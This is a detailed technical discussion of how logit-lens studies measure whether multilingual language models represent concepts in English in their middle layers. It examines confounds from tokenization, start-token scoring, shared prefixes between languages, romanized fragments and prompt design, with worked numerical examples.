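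Wu and colleagues found the same order in natural text. They gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia and compared the actual next Chinese token with its English translation. Since Chinese and English tokens rarely match one to one, they counted a position only if the next token was a complete Chinese word according to Jieba, a program that divides Chinese text into words, and had a translation in a Chinese–English dictionary. In their example, the English translation also had to be a single token.

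That example is 今天是开心的一天 ("Today is a happy day"), which Llama-3 divides into six tokens:

- 今天 (today) passes every test.
- 是 (is) is a complete word, but the dictionary translation takes more than one token.
- 开 and 心 are the two halves of 开心 (happy).
- 的一 joins a grammatical particle to the first character of the next word, 一天 (one day).
- 天 is the remaining half of 一天.

Only one token in six passes the filter. The filter excludes the word for "happy", although that word is common and has a single-word English translation. The remaining positions are therefore a selected sample of Chinese text, just as the 139 words are a selected sample of Chinese vocabulary. But the sentences come from Wikipedia instead of an artificial translation list, and the hidden states still gave the English token considerably more probability than the Chinese one after layer 17 and until layer 31. In early layers,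 neither token did better than chance.

To check the pattern without this filter, Wu and colleagues estimated how typical every token is of each language and applied these estimates to 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in English and Chinese. English dominated the middle layers of the English-centred models even when the text was Chinese. In Baichuan-2, trained mainly on Chinese, Chinese dominated these layers even when the text was English. The selection of single-token words cannot explain this difference, because this analysis did not use it.

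The figures from Schut and colleagues also suggest that token counts are not the main reason models differ in how often they go through English. Gemma 2 has more single-token words than Aya-23 in every language they counted, so it should go through English less if single tokens prevented this. Yet English equivalents appeared for 71% of the Mandarin words Gemma 2 generated, compared with 41% for Aya-23. Schut and colleagues think the mix of training languages may be one reason, since Aya-23 covers 23 languages and they list Gemma 2 as trained on English alone. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in size and design, and the percentages cover all the words the models wrote, not just those on the list.

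### Splitting the results by token count

A more direct control is to compare single-token words with split words in the same model, language and task. For each test word at a given layer, the researcher subtracts the score of the target-language word from the score of its English counterpart, then fits

English lead = a + b · (k − 1) + c · log(f)

where k is the number of tokens in the target word and f is its frequency relative to a typical test word. The value of a is the English lead for a single-token word of typical frequency, b is the lead that each additional token adds, and c allows for the effect of frequency. If splitting words causes the whole English phase, a should be close to zero and b positive. If English also leads for other reasons, a should be positive as well.

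The Chinese translation experiment suggests that a is positive, but it can't be used to estimate b because every word has k = 1. German is more useful because, of Wendler and colleagues' 287 prompts for translation into German, 126 have a single-token answer and 161 have a split one. For French, the numbers are 88 and 74. Russian has too few single-token words. If scores varied between words with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over the 15 Russian words in the repetition task would be uncertain by about ±0.15, compared with ±0.05 for the 139 Chinese words.

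No latent-language study appears to have published separate results for single-token and multi-token answers. Wendler and colleagues report the number of single-token answers for each language but draw one curve for all answers. Schut and colleagues break their results down by language and part of speech, and Bayazit and colleagues group theirs by language.

*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) used a similar regression to study why multilingual models are worse than monolingual ones at telling apart the senses of ambiguous words. Words with several tokens were associated with worse performance (coefficient −0.58, standard error 0.13), even when the regression included other possible causes. The Spanish study included both word frequency and how the tokenizer split each word, to separate their effects.

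Other studies avoid the restriction to single tokens. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) follows Zhong and colleagues in using the lens to estimate the probability of a whole answer, however many tokens it takes. *LinguaMap* (2026) joins the decoded tokens into complete words and identifies their language from their letters, so it doesn't have to assign a language to a fragment. Researchers can then include longer and rarer words, but the language identifier has few letters to work with when a word is short.

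## Scoring a word by its first tokens

When a word has no token of its own, the logit lens can score only its beginning, so Wendler and colleagues add up the probabilities of all possible beginnings. For a hidden state h and the correct word w in a language ℓ, their language score is

S(ℓ) = Σ P(t | h), summed over all tokens t in START(w)

Here P(t | h) is the probability that the lens assigns to token t, and START(w), the start-token set, contains every vocabulary token that could begin w. Bayazit and colleagues still used this score in 2026, for models with quite different tokenizers. The formula is the same for every language, but the start-token sets differ in size, and some of their tokens narrow down the word much less than others.

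### The sets for "flower" and 花

To build the set for "flower", a researcher lists its beginnings ("f", "fl", "flo", "flow", "flowe" and "flower") with and without a space in front, since the space makes a different token. The researcher then keeps the strings, out of these twelve, that are in the vocabulary. For example, if the vocabulary contained both versions of "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", the set would have eight tokens. The actual number depends on the tokenizer.

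The versions with a space are worth including because a middle layer that represents a flower may well favour " flower". No space precedes the answer in Wendler and colleagues' prompts, but most words in ordinary English text follow one. A study that counted only the version without a space would miss this probability and could fail to detect a pivot. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* warns that tokenization and all later processing are very sensitive to details such as whether the prompt ends with a space. The space on its own has to stay out of the set because it can precede any word.

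The list for 花 is shorter, with only two tokens. One is Llama-2's token for the whole character, and the other is its token for the byte E8. Llama-2 has a token for every possible byte so that it can spell characters its vocabulary lacks, a feature called byte fallback. UTF-8, the usual standard for storing text, encodes 花 as the three bytes E8 8A B1. The model could in principle start 花 with E8, so Wendler and colleagues count that token too.

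The definition also excludes some English forms, such as the capitalized "Flower" and the plural "flowers", because neither is a beginning of "flower". Chinese has no capitals and no plural form of 花, so these omissions can lower the English curve but not the Chinese one.

### Eight tokens against two

If a hidden state contained no information at all, the lens might spread its probability evenly over the 32,000 tokens. The scores would then be

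S(English) = 8 ÷ 32,000 = 0.00025

S(Chinese) = 2 ÷ 32,000 = 0.0000625

English scores four times as high, although the state favours no language. Llama-2's early layers come close to this case. A plot of raw scores hides the difference because both curves are close to zero. But if a study rescales the two scores to add up to one, English gets 80%.

Set size alone cannot produce the English phase in the middle layers. If probability were spread evenly over Llama-2's vocabulary, the English set would need 16,000 tokens to score 0.5. When English leads in Llama-2, most of the probability is on a handful of tokens, so an extra token in the set matters only if it is one of them. In the Chinese experiment, Wendler and colleagues needed to sum token probabilities only for some "corner cases". But their worked example of the sum is "flower" and 花, so it is not entirely clear how often extra tokens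 contributed to the Chinese curves.

### Tokens that begin too many words

A larger risk is that a token in the set gets probability because of a different word. The token "f" begins thousands of other English words, and it also begins French "fleur", which is a separate problem. "Flow" is itself a word, so a hidden state about a river could raise the score for "flower".

The byte E8 is even less specific. Unicode gives every character a number, and for characters like 花, UTF-8 puts the first four bits of that number into the first byte. E8 therefore begins every character from U+8000 to U+8FFF, about a fifth of the main block of Chinese characters, including 车 (vehicle), 西 (west) and 语 (language). Wendler and colleagues also count byte spellings for Russian, where D1 begins every lower-case letter from р to я, so it can start цветок (flower) but also река (river) and рыба (fish).

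For words that have their own token, these broad tokens probably add more noise than signal. A tokenizer normally splits the same string in the same way every time, so if "flower" has its own token, the training data rarely contains it as "f" followed by "lower". *Language Models over Canonical Bytepair Encodings* points out that models still give some probability to splits that never occur in their training data, and treats this as a mistake to correct. Most of the probability on "f" must therefore belong to words that the tokenizer does split after "f", and most of the probability on E8 to characters that have no token.

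So the language with the smaller set isn't always at a disadvantage. Suppose a hidden state encodes that the answer is a Chinese character but not which one. The lens might then assign high probability to the six bytes, E4 to E9, that begin nearly all common Chinese characters. The probability on E8 would count towards 花, raising the Chinese curve even though the state contains nothing about flowers. In a middle layer, this would make an English lead look smaller than it is. Wendler and colleagues report only the sums, so readers can't tell how much of a curve comes from "flower" or 花 and how much from "f" or E8.

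### Three other scores

Researchers can also score a word by one exact token, by the first token of the tokenizer's split, or by its whole sequence of tokens. The table shows what each method would count, assuming the eight-token set above and a tokenizer that splits the Estonian "lill" into "li" and "ll".

| Score | "flower" | 花 | "lill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact token | flower | 花 | no score |
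| The tokenizer's own first token | flower | 花 | li |
| All possible beginnings | f, fl, flow, flower, each with and without a space | 花, byte E8 | l, li, each with and without a space |
| Whole sequence | flower | 花 | li, then ll |

One exact token is the cleanest measure when both words have one. It misses " flower", however, and it cannot score "lill" at all.

Using the tokenizer's own first token gives each language a set of one token and, in this example, also avoids "f" and E8. But the first piece of a split word may be very weak evidence of that word. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico shows GPT-4's tokenizer dividing the French "voudrais" (would like) into "v", "oud" and "rais". Under this score, every word that the tokenizer splits after "v" would get the same result as "voudrais". Dumas, Wendler and colleagues give a similar example in *Separating Tongue from Thought*,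 where the first token of the French "nuage" (cloud) is "nu", which is also the French word for "naked". If the English "cloud" has its own token, each language still has one token, but the English one is much better evidence of the concept.

### The probability of the whole word

In their comparison of Japanese models, Zhong and colleagues avoid ambiguous first pieces by scoring the complete word. For a word that the tokenizer splits into tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, they proceed as follows:

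1. They apply the lens at a chosen layer after the prompt and record p₁, the probability of x₁.
2. They add x₁ to the prompt, run the model on it, and record p₂, the probability of x₂, at the same layer.
3. They continue to the end of the word and multiply the results.

This is the chain rule of probability:

P(w) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The score distinguishes "lill" from "linn" (town), which share the piece "li". But because it multiplies token probabilities, each uncertain token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.6, a one-token word scores 0.6 and a three-token word scores 0.6³ = 0.216. Zhong and colleagues do not correct for this. They mention that Llama-2 represents many Japanese characters as bytes, so a two-character word such as 原則 (principle) could take up to six tokens. At 0.6 per token, its score would be 0.047. They found that Japanese was nearly absent from Llama-2's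 middle layers when the answer was French or Chinese. The penalty on longer words may explain some of that, but they did not measure it.

The penalty does not always arise. If the prompt makes "lill" the obvious answer and the text already contains "li", a good model should give "ll" a probability close to 1 in its final layer. But a middle layer may not make this prediction yet. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that models combine the pieces of a split word into a representation of the whole word mainly in their early to middle layers. The state that the lens reads after "li" may therefore not yet identify the word, while a one-token English word has no second token to predict. English would then appear in earlier layers than Estonian because of how the words are split into tokens.

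The later probabilities also come from different hidden states. The researcher wants to know which language the state at the end of the prompt favours, and only p₁ comes from that state. The researcher supplies "li" before measuring p₂, so p₂ no longer reflects a choice between "flower" and "lill". A study that uses the chain rule should therefore report p₁ separately. If English leads on the whole word but not on p₁, it leads only because the later tokens lower the other word's score.

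In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn apply the chain rule to the full text of multiple-choice answers and normalise the result by answer length. A common way to normalise is to take the nth root of the product for an n-token answer, which gives an average probability per token. The three-token word in the example above then scores 0.6, the same as the one-token word.

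This correction can overshoot, because the last pieces of a word are often easy to predict. Suppose an Estonian word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.04, 0.95 and 0.95, and an English word has a single token with a probability of 0.2. The product for the Estonian word is 0.036, so the English word is more than five times as likely. After the correction, the Estonian word scores higher, at 0.33 (the cube root of 0.036), even though the state at the end of the prompt gave its first token a probability of only 0.04.

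Lim, Aji and Cohn compared the probability of answers in the language of the question with that of their English translations, using Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. In the smaller models, the English answers were more probable in the middle layers. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the answers in the original language were more probable from layer 22 onwards. The layer at which the two are equally probable depends on the length correction, so it deserves little weight. The difference between small and large Gemma models is better evidence because they share a tokenizer, so each answer has the same number of tokens in all of them. Even so, a larger model may just be better at completing a word split into several tokens once it has the first one.

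Ignoring token boundaries altogether would be more exact. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* presents algorithms that convert a model's predictions about tokens into predictions about characters, so a researcher can compute the probability of the text "flower" however the tokens divide it. The researcher then doesn't have to decide which beginnings to count. The result still depends on later hidden states, though, because computing the probability of a split word requires the model to process its first piece.

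### Accepting synonyms

All of these scores are inaccurate if the model assigns a higher probability to a correct answer that is missing from the list. Wendler and colleagues accepted one translation per word, and they suggest that their Estonian gap-filling results might have been better if they had also accepted synonyms. Dumas and colleagues accepted every expression that BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary and encyclopedia, lists for a concept. For SHOP in French, they counted "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique", and combined the start tokens of all three words into one set.

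Uneven coverage in BabelNet could give English more chances to score. If BabelNet lists five English words for a concept and only one Estonian word, the English set will usually be several times larger. Such an imbalance is plausible because BabelNet draws on WordNet, an English lexical database, and on Wikipedia, whose English edition is the largest. Dumas and colleagues note that BabelNet lacks definitions of some concepts in some languages, but that isn't direct evidence that its coverage of synonyms is uneven. They don't report how many expressions they counted in each language, so the size of any English advantage is unknown.

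A longer English list can be fair. If the lens gives "shop" 0.3 and "store" 0.2, 0.5 is a reasonable score for English, and the error is that the other language's list is missing synonyms. But long lists also add ambiguous words and more short beginnings. The French "commerce" can mean trade in general, so a hidden state about trade could count towards SHOP. Researchers can check how much list length matters by allowing the same number of expressions in each language, starting with the most common, and seeing whether English still leads.

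Coverage matters less for many of Dumas and colleagues' own conclusions than for a study that compares the heights of an English curve and an Estonian one. Dumas and colleagues look mainly at the layers where a score rises or falls after activation patching, and the set of first tokens for a given word stays the same at every layer.

### Subtracting the score of random words

Researchers should report how many start tokens they count for each language in every model they test. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a comparison is closer to eight start tokens against two or one against one. The counts can differ between models because a larger vocabulary usually contains more beginnings of the same word.

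They can also measure how much a set scores by accident. On the same prompt and at the same layer, they score unrelated words in the same language whose sets have the same size and similar members, and subtract the average:

adjusted S(w) = S(w) − average S(r) over random words r

For example, the byte spelling of 车 (vehicle) also begins with E8. If 车 has its own token, subtracting its score from that of 花 cancels the byte's probability and leaves P(花) − P(车). Subtracting the score of "floor" from that of "flower" can have a similar effect, because both token sets contain "f" and "fl". Averaging over many such words limits the effect of any one unusual choice.

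If "flower" scores 0.08 at some layer and 花 scores 0.03, English leads by 0.05. If the matched random words average 0.05 in English and 0.01 in Chinese, subtracting those averages leaves 0.03 and 0.02, and the lead falls to 0.01. If the random words score close to zero in both languages, the lead barely changes. When the lens spreads probability evenly over the vocabulary, both adjusted scores are zero, so the four-to-one advantage disappears.

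The subtraction cannot correct for missing synonyms, because a random word provides no information about which answers the list left out. It also leaves split words without a token of their own.

Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of concept words may shift absolute values, but they expect the trends to hold. That is reasonable for a large effect such as the English phase in Llama-2. The control would be more useful for Aya-23 and Apertus, where English was less prominent and a small amount of probability on the wrong tokens could make up much of the English score.

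## Word beginnings and scripts shared between languages

The token "an" is an article in English, the word for "year" in French and a preposition in German, so it can't identify a language by itself. Wendler and colleagues avoid this problem by following particular words, but related languages often have similar spellings for the same word. "Flower" and the French "fleur" both begin with "f" and "fl", so these tokens are in the start-token sets of both words, and any probability on them counts for both English and French.

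### How a shared prefix distorts both curves

Suppose a tokenizer has a token for "flower" but splits "fleur" into "fl" and "eur", and "f" and "fl" are its only tokens that can begin "fleur". In the last layer, the model gives "fl" a probability of 0.8, which counts toward both French and English. If "flower" receives another 0.05, English scores 0.85 and French 0.80, even though the model is about to write "fleur". French can never score higher than English on this word, because every token that counts for "fleur" also counts for "flower".

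A shared prefix can also hide an English pivot. If the tokenizer splits "photograph" into "photo" and "graph", a middle layer that favours the English word puts its probability on "photo". The French "photographier" gets the same score, so the measurement shows no lead for English.

Researchers can detect the worst cases of double counting by adding up the scores. The probabilities of different tokens add up to at most 1, so if the English and French scores total 1.65, as in the first example, some tokens have counted toward both languages. A total below 1 doesn't rule out double counting, since the shared tokens may have small probabilities.

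### Discarding words that begin like their English counterparts

Wendler and colleagues excluded words with shared beginning tokens, which helps explain why their repetition task has only 56 French words but 139 Chinese ones. They also removed some words after checking DeepL's translations.

Their counts for the translation task give an idea of how much the prefix rule cost. French appears there both as the language the model translates from and as the language it has to write. The lists have different lengths:

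| | Words translated into Chinese | Words translated from Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 118 | 57 | 61 |
| German | 120 | 104 | 16 |
| Russian | 115 | 115 | 0 |

The simplest explanation is that the researchers applied the prefix rule only to the language the model had to write, since only that language competes with English for probability. Russian would then lose no words, because no English word begins with a Cyrillic letter, while French would lose about half.

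The filter removes surprisingly few German words, considering how many everyday words German shares with English. This is probably because German nouns are capitalized, so "Hand" and "hand" start with different tokens and the pair can pass the filter. This creates a small bias against English. If the lens returns "Hand", it counts as German, although an English sentence can begin with the same token.

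The paper does not specify whether a single shared letter is enough to exclude a word. The start-token set for "flower" includes "f", so if the filter ignores single letters, probability on "s" still counts for both "seat" and "siège". Of the five French words in the paper's sample prompt, four (vertu, siège, montagne and fleur) begin with the same letter as their English translations, but only "montagne" and "fleur" share at least the first two. Excluding words that share one letter would therefore remove 80% of this tiny sample, while requiring two shared letters would remove 40%. The actual loss of 52% is not close enough to either figure to settle the question, but the code is public, so readers can check it.

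### Requiring every set to be separate, or keeping the overlap

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas and colleagues apply a broader rule because their activation-patching experiments involve two concepts at a time. A prompt pair might combine BOOK and LEMON and require scores for both in Italian, Chinese and English. That makes six sets of starting tokens, and no two sets may share a token. The rule therefore excludes accidental overlaps between unrelated words as well as overlaps between similar translations.

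Short beginnings are a problem here too. The paper's illustration uses the Italian words "libro" and "limone", which both begin with "li" and would break the rule if "l" or "li" counted as a starting token. The example start set for the German "Katze" (cat) lists "Katze" and "Kat" but not "K", so Dumas and colleagues may leave out very short beginnings.

Bayazit and colleagues' score itself has no such exclusion, so a token that fits two languages adds to both languages' scores unless the word list has already removed the pair. They then rescale the scores to sum to 1 across the candidate languages, which hides any total above 1.

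When a study compares many languages, a shared word beginning can look like a mixture of languages. The English "flower", French "fleur", Spanish "flor" and Italian "fiore" all begin with "f". If the lens put all its probability on the token "f", each of the four languages would receive 25% after rescaling. Bayazit and colleagues interpret such an even spread as mixing across languages, but here it would come from a single token.

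Keeping the overlapping words could change a published curve considerably. Suppose Wendler and colleagues had kept all 118 French words, including the 61 they apparently removed, and the last layer gave the shared tokens for those 61 a probability of 0.8. The English curve would then end at about 0.41 (61 ÷ 118 × 0.8) instead of near zero, even if the model always answered in French.

### What a sample without cognates can show

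Discarding the overlapping words solves the scoring problem but changes what the study measures. Most of the discarded words are cognates, which have a common origin and a similar form. The remaining French words look the least like English.

A model may process cognates differently from the remaining words. The row for "photo" in the unembedding matrix is trained on both English and French text, so the two languages may share more of the computation for "photographier" than for "neige" (snow). Results from the remaining words could then understate the role of English in producing cognates. But a model may also rely less on English when it has already learned the French spelling from English text. The sample gives no evidence for either possibility. A token for a word such as "table", which English and French spell the same way, can't be assigned to just one of the languages.

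Researchers could keep the cognates by scoring the shared tokens separately. Let E be the probability on tokens that fit only the English word, F the probability on those that fit only the French word, and B the probability on those that fit both. The true English lead then lies between two limits:

lowest lead = E − (F + B)

highest lead = (E + B) − F

If E is 0.40, F is 0.05 and B is 0.20, English leads by at least 0.15, whichever language the shared tokens belong to. If E is 0.30, B is 0.40 and F is still 0.05, English's lead could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.65, so the data don't show which language leads. Plotting B as a third curve would show at which layers this happens. For a word like "fleur" in the first example, which has no tokens of its own, a researcher can add "fl" to the prompt and see whether the model continues with "eur". But that test reads a later hidden state, so it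 doesn't directly measure the state at the end of the original prompt.

### Choosing languages with different scripts

Another solution is to avoid languages that use the Latin alphabet. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More from Less*, trained models on translated questions and used the logit lens to see how this changed the middle layers. The models classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, answering in the language of the review. Some overlap between the answer words is almost unavoidable in European languages that use the Latin alphabet, since "positive" is "positif" in French and "positiv" in German. The researchers noted that shared prefix tokens would introduce errors, so they tested only Chinese, Japanese and Russian.

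In all three languages, Mistral-7B gave probability to the English answer before the answer in the target language, both before and after the additional training. Shared prefixes can't explain this or the English phase that Wendler and colleagues found for Chinese and Russian, so the English phase in these models is not just a product of similar spelling. But the result from Zhang and colleagues depends on only two possible answers per language and provides no evidence about French or German. They found no English phase in Qwen1.5, whose training text includes a large share of Chinese.

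Avoiding the Latin alphabet doesn't help if the remaining languages share another script. Japanese and Chinese have many characters in common, such as 花, which means "flower" in both. This overlap matters when researchers need to distinguish Chinese from Japanese, but not when they compare only English with Chinese.

In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) applied the logit lens to models trained to reason in Japanese, at the point where they were about to write the first token of their reasoning. He couldn't separate Japanese from Chinese tokens, so he reported only English against non-English. On science questions in English, the model trained to reason in Japanese and the Japanese model it was built from had similar curves through most layers. In the last few layers, the model trained to reason in Japanese shifted towards non-English tokens, while the original model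 shifted towards English.

The category "non-English" hid a difference between the models, though. When Jinnai inspected individual tokens, he found mostly Japanese in the model trained to reason in Japanese and many Chinese tokens in the others. Labelling every non-English token Japanese would have missed this difference, as would labelling them all Chinese, which would also have been wrong about the model of most interest.

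The problem is much smaller for finished text. Jinnai counted a reasoning trace as Japanese if it contained at least one character of hiragana, a Japanese syllabary that Chinese doesn't use. Almost any Japanese sentence contains hiragana, but a single token often doesn't, so the same test fails inside the model.

### Latin letters that are not English

Researchers can also mistake another language for English when the answer is in a non-Latin script. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *RomanLens*, found that models sometimes spell a word in Latin letters in their later layers before producing it in its own script, which they call latent romanization. When Llama-2-7B translated the French word for "door" into the Hindi दरवाज़ा ("darwaza"), the lens returned fragments such as "aza" between layers 20 and 29, before the Hindi characters appeared.

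Some of these fragments are also English words. In translations into Hebrew, the word for "time" (romanized as "zman") produced "man" and "an". The Greek word for "love" ("agape") produced "ape". A study that counts every Latin-script token as English would count all of these fragments, and one that looks tokens up in an English dictionary would still count "man", "an" and "ape".

To measure how common this is, Saji and colleagues examined the last ten layers while a model generated each token of a word. At each layer, they counted the generation steps in which some piece of the romanized word had a probability above 0.1. A layer's latent fraction is the share of steps counted, averaged over the test words. If a word takes four steps and one of them is counted at a given layer, the word's latent fraction at that layer is 0.25.

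Saji and colleagues found latent romanization in six of the seven languages they measured (Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian), but not in Chinese. For translation from English with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the latent fraction in most languages ranged from 0 to 0.01 at the first token of the answer and from 0 to 0.2 at the last. They suggest that the model has more to decide at the start of a word and is more certain of its prediction at the end.

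These rates mean the risk depends on what a study measures. Wendler and colleagues read only the first token, where romanized pieces rarely reached the threshold, and their main experiment used Chinese, where Saji and colleagues found none. They also counted only tokens that could begin the English translation, so "hua", the romanized form of 花, can't raise the score for "flower". Latent romanization is therefore a poor explanation for their English curve.

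Mistaking romanized text for English is a greater risk for studies that read every step of a word and classify whatever the lens returns. At the last token, up to one word in five had a romanized piece in a given layer. A study that treated these pieces as English would report English where the model was spelling Hindi, and the English phase would appear to last longer. In Saji and colleagues' example, Llama-2-13B translates "door" into Arabic. The lens returns "door" and "gates" through many layers, then briefly "Bab", the romanized Arabic word, and finally Arabic script. Sorting by script would merge "door" and "Bab" into a single Latin phase.

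The measured rates could be too low or too high. A romanized token with a probability of 0.09 doesn't count, so the rate could be zero even if every word had one. The pieces also include single letters, and a high probability for "a" could come from the English article. Saji and colleagues discarded samples in which the romanized word shared a token with the English translation, and by their definition a single letter is enough. Their example "rassi", the Hindi word for "rope", would be discarded because it shares "r" with the English word. Discarding these samples makes their figures cleaner, but it also means they didn't measure how often romanized fragments would count towards an English word.

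In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) tested transliteration, in which the model rewrites a word in another script without translating it. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into the script used for Hindi, its layers showed "ka", "adu" and "va", pieces of the romanized "kaduva". Similar fragments appeared in five models from the Llama and Aya families. They appeared consistently more often than in the translation, repetition and gap-filling tasks of the earlier study, although the paper shows the rates only in graphs. Because the fragments are spellings of the Malayalam word rather than English translations, Latin letters in the middle layers are not by themselves evidence of an English pivot.

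Gurgurov and colleagues argue that the model writes in Latin script by default. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, they switched off ten attention heads, components that carry information between token positions. The model then switched from the native script to Latin letters in 20% of cases, and never switched the other way. A model could default to both Latin script and English, so a study needs separate scores to tell the two apart. The simplest way is to plot separate curves for the English translation, the romanized word and the native-script word, and to choose test words whose romanized pieces don't overlap with the translation.

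The tokenizer may also contribute to the effect. Gurgurov and colleagues note that newer tokenizers such as Llama-3's break Hindi script into bytes. The lens can then return a readable "ka" but no readable equivalent in the native script, which could make romanization look more prominent than it is.

### Sorting tokens by script, letters or function words

Some studies don't follow particular words at all and instead apply a mask, a rule that selects all tokens or characters of a certain kind. Gurgurov and colleagues used a mask based on script. They divided tokens by whether they begin with a Latin or a native-script character and computed

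script margin = log(total probability of native-script tokens ÷ total probability of Latin-script tokens)

A positive margin means that native script is more probable. This measure suits their question because it needs no word list and includes every spelling of the answer. It would not work as a measure of English, since the Latin group also contains French, German and romanized Hindi.

Qian and Scherrer identified the language of generated text by its script when the two languages had different scripts. For related languages with the same script, they used letters found in only one of the two, such as "æ" and "ø" in Norwegian and "ä" and "ö" in Swedish. They recorded a switch to the new language when its letters made up at least half of these distinguishing letters in the output. They chose this method because automatic language identification can be unreliable for short texts in closely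 related languages.

Letters exclusive to one language are better for identifying the language of a sentence than of a single token, because most tokens contain none. French and German use all 26 English letters, so no letter identifies a token as English. The absence of accents doesn't either, since French words such as "montagne" have none.

For English, a mask of function words that exist only in English is more useful, because it provides positive evidence. It would leave out "an" but keep "the". The table shows how the three masks would treat some examples:

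| Token | Script | Exclusive letters | English function words |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | Latin | no result | English |
| an | Latin | no result | left out |
| flower | Latin | no result | not counted |
| man, from Hebrew "zman" | Latin | no result | not counted |
| før ("before") | Latin | Norwegian or Danish | not counted |
| 花 | Chinese or Japanese | no result | not counted |

The function-word mask avoids most, but not all, cognates and romanized fragments. The token "the" can begin the French word "thermique" (thermal) and is also the usual romanized spelling of थे, the Hindi word for "were". Because "the" is a frequent token, it may also gain probability whatever the language of the prompt. Researchers can check for this by running the same count with function words found only in French or only in German. If those words also gain probability in the middle layers on prompts that contain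 neither language, the mask is detecting common short words in general.

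## Choosing the task and the prompt

An English curve also depends on the task. A model repeating a word can copy it from a few tokens back, but a model filling a gap in a sentence must work out which word is missing and then find it in the right language. The prompt may also contain English, either directly or through a sentence translated from it, and the curve may then reflect the prompt more than the model.

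### Three tasks for the same word

Wendler and colleagues used three tasks, and Bayazit and colleagues reused them in 2026. The third is usually called a cloze task, the standard name for gap-filling. For the word 花 ("flower"), the prompts end like this, with the cloze sentence still in English:

| Task | End of the prompt | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | `Français: "fleur" - 中文: "` | Understand the French word and express its meaning in Chinese |
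| Repetition | `中文: "花" - 中文: "` | Copy a word it can see |
| Cloze | `A "___" is often given as a gift and can be found in gardens.` | Infer the concept from a description and express it in Chinese |

The word "Answer" and an opening quotation mark follow the cloze sentence, so the model begins its answer after the same mark in all three tasks.

A translation prompt specifies the concept almost completely, but a cloze sentence often fits several words. "Rose" would also suit the sentence about gifts and gardens. If a middle layer gives "rose" a probability of 0.4, that probability counts toward neither the English nor the Chinese curve. Low curves in a cloze task can therefore mean that the model spreads probability over several concepts, whatever language it uses.

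Repeating a word does not require knowing its meaning, yet when Llama-2 repeats German, French or Russian words, the probability of the English equivalent still rises first (Chinese is the exception). Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model has to understand the examples to recognise that the task is copying, and that this understanding happens in a concept space close to English. But the model needs only the concept of copying to recognise the task. Their explanation therefore works only if the model also represents the word's meaning while it works out the task, which is plausible but untested.

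### How English gets into a prompt

The most obvious way to confound a translation task is to use English as the source language. If the model has to translate "flower" into Chinese, the English word is already in the prompt, so its high probability in a middle layer could come from the input. Wendler and colleagues therefore left English sources out of their combined translation curves and plotted them separately.

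Their other results suggest that a word does not gain probability just by being in the prompt, since the French "fleur" never did. English words might behave differently. Researchers can check by comparing the English probability curves for the same words translated from English and from French. If "flower" reaches the same probability in both, its presence in the prompt adds little.

Translating into English cannot reveal an English pivot, because the English word is then the correct answer, but it provides a reference for timing. If the probability of "flower" rises at the same layer whether the model is translating "fleur" into English or into Chinese, the early part of the rise probably does not depend on the target language.

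Language labels in the prompt are easier to overlook. Wendler and colleagues wrote each label in its own language, "Français" and "中文". Their translation prompts have four worked examples and a final line, each with two labels, so writing "French" and "Chinese" instead would add ten English words. They report no comparison with English labels, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The worked examples show the model the format and the language of the answer. Wendler and colleagues drew them at random from the other test words, which keeps any single example from influencing every prompt. But they gave four examples for translation and only two for cloze. Bayazit and colleagues did the same, and also gave four for copying. When copying gives a clearer signal than cloze, the two extra examples may be part of the reason. Running both tasks with two examples and again with four would separate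 the effect of the task from the effect of the number of examples.

Cloze sentences translated from English can favor English answers even when they contain no English words. Wendler and colleagues had GPT-4 write an English sentence for each word, removed the word, and translated the sentence with DeepL. Each sentence was therefore written to fit the English word, but its translation may call for a different word. One of their English sentences describes a solid mineral material, and the answer is "rock". If the Chinese test word were 石, a model could reasonably answer 岩石, a common word for rock that begins with a different character. The Chinese score would then stay low even though the answer was correct, while "rock" would still count toward the English score.

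Translation can also make the missing word easier to predict in the other language. A German version of the flower sentence would begin with "Eine", which shows that the missing noun is feminine and rules out "Ball" and "Stein" (stone). The English "A" fits "flower", "ball" and "stone" equally well.

To measure the effect of translation, researchers could have native speakers write half of the sentences in the target language and translate those into English. If English leads by the same amount on both halves, the direction of translation does not explain the lead.

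### Where to read the hidden state

Even a small shift in token position can change what the curve measures. At the opening quotation mark, the model has to choose the first token of its answer, but at the end of "fleur" it is predicting the closing quotation mark. The probabilities of "flower" and 花 at that earlier position are therefore weak evidence of the answer's language.

Chat model software may insert control tokens after the prompt to mark where the reply begins. Bayazit and colleagues still took their readings at the end of the original prompt, to avoid comparing a quotation mark in one model with a control token in another. They found only modest differences between base models and versions trained to follow instructions.

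Ordinary text has no position that calls for a single answer. For sentences and exam questions, Bayazit and colleagues started at the middle of the text and combined the results from five consecutive positions. At the average rates Ovcharov measured, five tokens cover about four English words (5 ÷ 1.23) but fewer than two Estonian words (5 ÷ 2.78). More of the Estonian positions would therefore fall inside a word, where the model is finishing a word it has already started. Such positions could lower the English curve even if the model chooses new words through English. Taking results only at the ends of words would avoid this.

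### Why the final answer matters

If the model never produces the correct word in the target language, an English phase in the middle is hard to interpret.

This happened in the Estonian cloze task. After the last layer of Llama-2-7B, the correct Estonian word had a probability of 0%. In the middle layers, where the lens returned English, the Estonian probability was slightly above zero. A plot of the middle layers alone would look like evidence of a pivot, but there are at least three ways to read it:

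- The model identified the concept and expressed it in English, but did not know the Estonian word.
- It answered with an Estonian synonym that was missing from the list of accepted answers.
- The translated sentence was faulty and led the model to a different word.

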